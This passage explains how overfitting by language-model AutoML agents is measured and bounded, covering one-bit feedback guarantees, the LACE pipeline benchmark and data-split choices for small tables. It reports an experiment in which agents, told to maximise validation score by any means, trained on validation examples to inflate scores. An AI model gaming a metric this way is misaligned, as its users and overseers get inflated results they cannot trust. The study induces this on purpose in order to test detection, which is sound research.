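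To check that their method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced it by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. The agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. New agents given a 128-token note failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 results without such a gap.

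### What the guarantee is worth with 100 examples

One-bit feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the agent may try at most T models and the search stops after at most K improvements. The feedback up to the j-th improvement is a string of yeses and noes. The first answer is always yes, so there are only

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible strings. With the training data and the agent's random choices fixed, each string leads to one particular model. The agent can therefore end up with at most N_j different models at that point, however cleverly it searches. A standard bound on the error of one score, applied to all of them at once, gives

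$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of validation examples and δ_j is the accepted probability of failure at that step. With an overall probability of at least 95%, every improved model's validation accuracy is within ε_j of its true accuracy.

The validation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 examples (or 5 million tokens of text). Bertran and colleagues used T = 50 and K = 7. The table applies the same formula to smaller sets.

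| Validation examples | Margin at the first improvement (percentage points) | Margin at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 | ±4.7 |
| 1,000 | ±5.3 | ±10.5 |
| 100 | ±16.8 | ±33.2 |
| 20 | ±37.5 | ±74.3 |

With 5,000 examples, a rise of just over 7 points between the first and seventh improvement would prove that the agent had made real progress. With 100 examples, the rise would have to be 50 points. A tighter version of the bound helps only a little. If the seventh model is right on 85 of 100 examples, its true accuracy is above 52% by the simple formula and above 54% by the tighter one.

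These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller. In the earlier example, the best of 50 equally good configurations scored about 4 points too high on 100 examples. So the bound shows that restricting the feedback to one bit no longer guarantees much, not that an agent will overfit a small dataset.

The experiments by Bertran and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because none combined a small validation set with ordinary feedback, the combination relevant to a table of 100 patients. Some validation sets in the overfitting test were small, with only 200 examples for one image task, but there the agents also had direct access to the examples and aggressive instructions.

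The one-bit answer would be unreliable on such a table, since a single patient can change it from no to yes. The reproduction test would also be weaker. If the original model scores 80%, a result 5% worse is 76%, and on 100 examples that four-point difference is only one standard error of a single score.

### Evolving pipelines for ordinary tables

Kitharidis and colleagues studied the setting closest to ordinary AutoML. Their evolutionary tool, LACE, uses a language model to make the mutations. The language model first writes four pipeline programs. In each of eight rounds, it then writes 12 revisions, each based on one of the four best programs so far. For each revision, it receives one random instruction: change the type of model, refine the data preparation, or add a model to a small combination or remove one from it.

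The language model receives only the approximate number of rows and the number and types of columns. This makes it harder for the model to recognise a public dataset that may have been in its training data. Separate software runs and scores the programs, and the prompt prohibits any tuning or cross-validation inside them.

The test covered 68 classification tasks with between 100 and 4.9 million rows. Each rival had as much time as LACE took, and none could use neural networks. The results below are for LACE with GPT-5.4-mini, the best of three language models.

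| Rival | Tasks LACE won | Tasks LACE lost | Median lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 33 | 35 | 0.00 |
| auto-sklearn | 50 | 18 | 0.23 |
| XGBoost with fixed settings | 48 | 20 | 0.37 |
| H2O AutoML | 61 | 7 | 1.02 |

All the differences except the one with AutoGluon were statistically significant. Writing programs freely therefore worked about as well as the best conventional search and slightly better than the others.

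The search also seems to have overfitted very little. Across 611 runs with all three language models, the median improvement from the first program to the last was 3.21 points in validation and 2.95 on the test folds. Validation scores improved in 609 runs and test scores in 586.

The test figure is probably a little too favourable, though. LACE runs one search for all ten cross-validation folds and scores each program by its average result on validation parts drawn from each fold's training data. A row in one fold's test part is in the training data of the other nine folds. If each validation part is an independent random fifth of its fold's training data, LACE uses about 87% of all rows both to choose the program and to test it. Nested cross-validation would avoid this. The bias should be negligible with a million rows but could matter with 100.

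Results varied little from run to run. On five tasks of different sizes, the standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points. The lowest figure came from a task too large for an older version of TabPFN, which handles up to about 50,000 rows. All five runs used the same ten test folds, so these figures don't include the variation due to which examples happened to be in the dataset or in each fold.

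Kitharidis and colleagues also ranked the methods separately by number of rows, but without significance tests, and they warn that results for groups of fewer than ten tasks are unreliable. With 100 rows, the ten validation parts contain 180 predictions, so changing one prediction moves the score by 0.56 points. The typical successful revision in the study improved the score by only 0.23 points, which is too small a change to detect on a table of that size.

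In a side experiment, the researchers installed TabPFN, a pretrained model, without mentioning it in the prompt, and none of 5,000 programs used it. When the prompt mentioned it, 39 of 50 final pipelines included it, and accuracy on one task rose by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Pretrained models are currently the strongest default on small tables, so a user who wants an agent to consider one should mention it in the prompt.

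### Why fixed splits helped here when fresh ones can help elsewhere

AIRA2 did better when it evaluated every program on the same data split, while Nagler and colleagues found that an ordinary search can do better when every configuration gets a new split. These results come from different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict.

A shared split is better for comparing two particular programs. Suppose one program is truly 2 points more accurate than another, and each is scored on 100 examples. If both are scored on the same examples and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the better program scores higher about 79% of the time. If they are scored on separate sets of examples, this falls to about 64%. Fresh splits help only when the score comes from a single holdout and a fixed split would favour a whole group of similar configurations.

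In Nagler and colleagues' experiments, the same software drew every split by the same rule, so no configuration had a systematic advantage. The agents in the comparison version of AIRA2 chose their own validation procedures. One program might use five-fold cross-validation, while another might use a single holdout or a random split that puts recordings from the same patient in both the training and validation sets. These choices add noise and also shift the expected score, and averaging does not remove that shift.

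The agents often used five-fold cross-validation, which is a further reason to doubt that new splits were the main cause. Redrawing the folds made almost no difference in Nagler and colleagues' experiments, so it would be surprising if it lowered an agent's result by 15 percentile points. Bugs and inconsistent procedures are a more plausible explanation, although nobody has tested the possible causes separately.

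Evolutionary search may also make fresh data splits riskier, because AIRA2 would be most likely to choose a program with a lucky score as a parent for as long as that program ranked first.

Copying AIRA2's scheme with 100 patients would leave 10 for the search and 10 for the final choice. An accuracy of 80% measured on 10 patients has a standard error of 12.6 points, and many programs would tie. It makes more sense to have outside code score every program on the same cross-validation splits, which keeps AIRA2's consistency without its proportions. The instructions for one of the agents in *DrugSAGE* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, follow this pattern by requiring every program to use the same five seeded splits and print the mean and standard deviation of its scores.

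Cross-validation makes it harder to hide the labels, because every patient is in the training part at some point. An agent that can open the data file can therefore see all the labels. LACE avoids this by giving its language model only the scores and a summary of the table, while separate software runs the programs. But the agent then can't look at the data and notice, for example, that a column contains impossible blood pressures.
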